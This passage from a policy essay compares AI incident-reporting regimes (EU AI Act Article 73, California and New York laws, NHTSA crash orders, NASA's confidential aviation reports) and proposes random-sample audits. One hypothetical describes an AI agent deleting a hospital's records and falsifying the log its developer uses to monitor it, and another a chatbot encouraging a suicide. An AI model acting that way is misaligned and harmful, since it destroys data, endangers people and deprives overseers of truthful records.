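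Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate the incident, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has told the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*). This is an advance on a news-based database, but the investigator is the company whose product may have caused the harm, and nobody has to publish what it finds. National authorities must report every serious incident to the European Commission, so the Commission should eventually hold most of the reports, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that it has no mandate to combine or share them.

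### Did the EU's delay move Article 73?

In July 2026 the EU postponed many of its rules on high-risk AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delays Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 is in a different chapter and its date did not change, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

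However, Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are in one of the postponed sections. A provider could reasonably argue that it has nothing to report until those rules apply. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* instead treats the duty as already applicable to AI in certain regulated products. The argument that the duty has little effect for now seems stronger, but it is an inference from how the articles fit together and is not explicitly stated in the amendment.

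Another provision may matter for longer. A high-risk system that is on the market before the postponed rules start to apply is exempt from the Act's main duties unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption even covers new copies of the same model. A company could launch a hiring tool in November 2027, go on selling it unchanged for years and never owe a report under Article 73. (If the tool is meant for public authorities, the exemption ends in August 2030.)

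### Three events under the three laws

If a man dies by suicide after a chatbot has encouraged him for several weeks, Article 73 probably doesn't apply, because an ordinary chatbot is not on the EU's list of high-risk uses. Article 55 does apply if the underlying model has systemic risk, and the code of practice gives the model's provider ten days to report after learning of the death and the possible link. In California and New York, the company would not have to report the death, because one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophic risk, nobody stole the weights, and the developer didn't lose control of the model in the sense the law seems to intend.

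Starting in July 2027, California's separate law on companion chatbots, SB 243, will require companies to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. That is a useful count of exposure, but it doesn't include deaths.

If an AI agent starts to delete a hospital's patient records and a technician stops it before anything is lost, the near miss is not a serious incident in the EU, because no harm has occurred. It is a critical safety incident in California or New York only if the agent also deceived its developer, for example by falsifying the log that the developer uses to monitor it, and the deception materially raised catastrophic risk. The clause on deception is the only part of the three laws that applies before somebody is hurt, and it covers only one failure mode.

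The laws also differ on harms spread across many people. A hiring tool might mark down 50,000 applicants with a gap in their work history, mostly women who had stayed home with children. California and New York wouldn't require a report. In the EU, this could be unlawful sex discrimination and therefore a breach of fundamental rights. If so, the provider would have to report it within 15 days, or within two if it counts as a "widespread infringement" across several countries.

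But the deadline starts only when the provider or the employer using the tool becomes aware of the incident. Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that the Commission's draft guidance would give the employer 24 hours to tell the provider. The employer has no reason to suspect anything, so the 24 hours may never begin, and the harm could go unreported even though the EU's definition covers it.

Each law requires people to report what they know, so it can reveal failures that companies have noticed and kept quiet about, and there may be many of these. It does much less to reveal failures that nobody has noticed.

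### What crash reports let regulators do

The United States has run the longest test of mandatory reporting for anything close to AI. In June 2021, its vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, issued a Standing General Order that requires named companies to report certain crashes. These are crashes in which an automated driving system, or a driver-assistance system that both steers and controls speed, was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. Companies originally had to report the most serious ones within a day.

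The reports have led to investigations. In October 2024, NHTSA opened one into about 2.4 million Teslas after it found four reports of crashes in sun glare, fog or dust with the company's "Full Self-Driving" software in use. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. Four reports are too few to calculate a crash rate, but they suggested that the cameras might fail when visibility is poor.

The data are much weaker for comparing companies. NHTSA's first release, in June 2022, listed 392 crashes with driver assistance over about ten months, and 273 of these involved Teslas. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, while some other manufacturers had to wait for a customer to complain, so Tesla knew about more of its crashes. The order also doesn't require companies to report how many miles people drive with the systems on. Without the mileage, nobody could tell whether Tesla's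 count was higher because its software was more dangerous, because people used it more, or because the company learned of more of its crashes.

NHTSA narrowed the order effective June 2025, partly to reduce the burden on companies. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash. They no longer have to report driver-assistance crashes that were reportable only because a vehicle needed towing, and they must report minor crashes of automated vehicles only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

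The new threshold makes it harder to interpret the fall in driverless-car crashes per mile that Mengesha and colleagues found between 2024 and 2025. At the 2024 rate, the cars would have had about 1,760 crashes in 2025, but companies reported 1,021. To explain the whole fall, the threshold would have had to exclude about 740 crashes from the reports in just over six months. It probably explains only part of the fall, but the published counts aren't enough to determine how much.

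Companies also have to report honestly and on time. In August 2025, NHTSA began examining why Tesla had filed some reports months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

The worst known case involved Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then pulled toward the side of the road with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

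Cruise filed its report to NHTSA on time but left out the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had planned to show officials a video in meetings rather than describe what happened, but a poor internet connection interrupted the video and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which said it learned of the dragging from another agency, suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash.

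Cruise's first report omitted the details that mattered most for a safety rule. An engineer reading it would have concluded that a human driver caused an almost unavoidable collision. The full account showed that the car had misclassified the type of crash and lost track of the pedestrian, and Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software. Cruise later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and a further $500,000 to settle a criminal charge over the false report. A reporting duty therefore needs someone who can check the reports against the video and logs.

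### NASA's confidential reports

Aviation has a different scheme for events that fall short of an accident. In December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood when they could descend, came down too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after the same misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn TWA's.

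The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a programme for reporting such events, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. So in 1976 the FAA handed the task to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others.

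People who report get limited immunity. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and files a report within ten days, the FAA may still find that a violation occurred but won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence. The immunity doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, or any pilot the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years.

NASA's analysts may call the reporter for more detail. They then send back the slip with the reporter's name, remove other names, and delete or make vague any dates and places that might identify somebody. NASA publishes the edited account and can send an alert to the FAA if the danger is urgent.

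NASA warns users not to use the number of reports to measure how often something happens. Reporting is voluntary, and pilots have more reason to report mistakes the FAA might punish. If 800 reports describe aircraft at the wrong altitude, the true number of such events could be many times higher. NASA also doesn't verify most accounts. The system is designed to find out what can go wrong and why, which the reporter often knows from having been in the cockpit.

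This immunity would be hard to copy for AI. Pilots need a licence, so the FAA's promise not to suspend it gives them a reason to report. AI developers don't need one, and a regulator's promise not to fine them wouldn't protect them from the lawsuits that McGregor thinks they fear. Legislators could bar the use of reports in court, as US law does for the NTSB's accident reports, but victims would still need access to the underlying logs. Otherwise, a company could keep evidence out of court by putting it in a report.

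### Broad duties, narrow duties and who investigates

Wei and Heim compare incident reporting systems in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicines. They classify each system by seven features: its goal, who reports to whom, the type of incident, how close the event came to harm, whether reporting is mandatory, whether the reporter is anonymous, and what happens after a report arrives.

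The goal of a reporting system affects most of its other design choices. Learning requires frank accounts, which people give more readily in confidence and without fear of punishment, while holding companies accountable requires names, compulsion and penalties. Few systems manage both, so Wei and Heim suggest building separate ones. The EU has combined the two goals in one system. In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the European Commission lists the purposes of Article 73 as detecting risks early, ensuring accountability, enabling quick action and building trust.

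Wei and Heim argue for broad coverage because different people see different parts of the problem. They cite an estimate that 91 per cent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife in the United States reach the FAA's database. Most of the reports come through one central channel, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff filed 7 per cent of all the reports and added information to another 7 per cent that others had filed. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different kinds of aviation worker. With AI, the model's developer, the company that builds a product on it and the person who uses the product may each know a different part of what happened.

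DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism of the EU's definition of a serious incident, because many of its terms are vague or undefined, so companies can't easily build a reporting procedure around them. A company that fears a penalty for leaving something out may report every doubtful case, and officials could then miss the important ones. To limit duplication, the EU requires sectors that already have equivalent reporting duties, such as finance and medical devices, to report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73. This saves work, but companies then report a death involving an AI medical device to the medical device regulator, so anyone studying deaths involving AI has to search several sets of records.

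In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, written for CSET, Dixon and Frase (2024) propose combining the approaches. Companies would have to report certain incidents, staff and organisations could report others voluntarily, and the public would have its own simple channel. A central authority would set minimum requirements for every report, and each sector could add to them. They base this on experience in American health care, where voluntary schemes missed incidents and collected data that nobody could compare. They also want software to record technical details automatically, which would help when a company's written account is incomplete, as Cruise's was.

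The hybrid proposal looks better than any of the three laws for near misses. A duty to report everything that might have caused harm would be nearly impossible to define or enforce. A confidential voluntary channel avoids that problem because it lets reporters judge what is worth reporting. Mandatory reporting is better suited to deaths and serious injuries, which are easier to define and which companies have the strongest reasons to hide.

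Dixon and Frase would also create an independent agency to investigate significant incidents, much as the NTSB does for transport. Its main advantage would be the power to set its own scope, which the outside researchers at OpenAI lacked. But it would be slow and could handle only a few cases a year, and somebody would still have to choose them from the incidents people had noticed.

### Investigating a random sample

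All these proposals begin with an event that somebody thought was worth reporting. Investigators could instead draw a random sample of cases from a system's ordinary operation and examine all of them, including those nobody had complained about. A harm that nobody noticed would then be as likely to be selected as one that made the news.

Suppose the hiring tool rejects a million applicants a year, 15,000 of them wrongly, and only 20 of those applicants suspect the software and complain. A reporting law that worked perfectly would give the regulator 20 cases. If experienced recruiters instead rechecked 2,000 random rejections, without seeing the tool's scores, they should find about 30 wrong ones. With *N* rejections in total, *n* in the sample and *k* found to be wrong, the estimated yearly total is

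$$\hat H = N\,\frac{k}{n} = 1{,}000{,}000\times\frac{30}{2{,}000}=15{,}000$$

The true figure could be between about 10,000 and 21,000 because of sampling error alone. This estimate is still far more informative than 20 complaints, and the sample measures exposure as well as harm.

It also provides the comparison group that incident records lack. If 24 of the 30 wrongly rejected applicants (80 per cent) had a gap in their work history, compared with 200 of the other 1,970 (10 per cent), the gap is an obvious candidate for a contributing factor. Someone who read only the complaints couldn't tell whether gaps were common among all rejected applicants.

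Uber could have used the same method on the video from inside its test cars before the Tempe crash. If operators were using their phones on one trip in ten, a random sample of 50 trips would have had a 99.5 per cent chance of including at least one of those trips. Some airlines similarly put trained observers in the cockpit on ordinary flights to note the crew's errors and how the crew deals with them. Crews may behave better than usual because they know they are being watched, but this is less of a problem when reviewers use existing logs.

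Random samples are poor at finding very rare harm. If a chatbot does something dangerous once in ten million conversations, reviewers who read 2,000 will almost certainly miss it. They can improve their chances by sampling suspicious conversations more heavily and weighting the results to correct for this. Suppose an automatic filter flags 10,000 conversations out of a million. Reviewers read 1,000 of the flagged ones and find 50 harmful, which implies 500 in total. They also read 1,000 of the 990,000 that the filter passed and find one harmful, which implies 990 among the rest. An estimate from a single case is extremely rough (the true number could be 25 or 5,500), but it gives the developer reason to suspect that the filter may be missing most of the harm, which reports about flagged conversations could not have shown.

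The reviewers also have to recognise harm. A chat log doesn't record what the user did afterwards, so reviewers might need to follow up with some users, who would have to agree. Reading randomly chosen private conversations is an intrusion, so the sample would have to be small, secure and stripped of names where possible. The sample also can't include failure modes that haven't occurred yet.

The EU already has a legal basis for such sampling. Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, but Mengesha and colleagues note that it doesn't specify how to analyse the data. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, with a template that A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes as voluntary. The guidance could ask providers to review a random sample of decisions each year and to state how many decisions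 the system made in total. The AI Office supervises systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. It can order these companies to keep their data and give access to their systems, so it could draw a sample itself.
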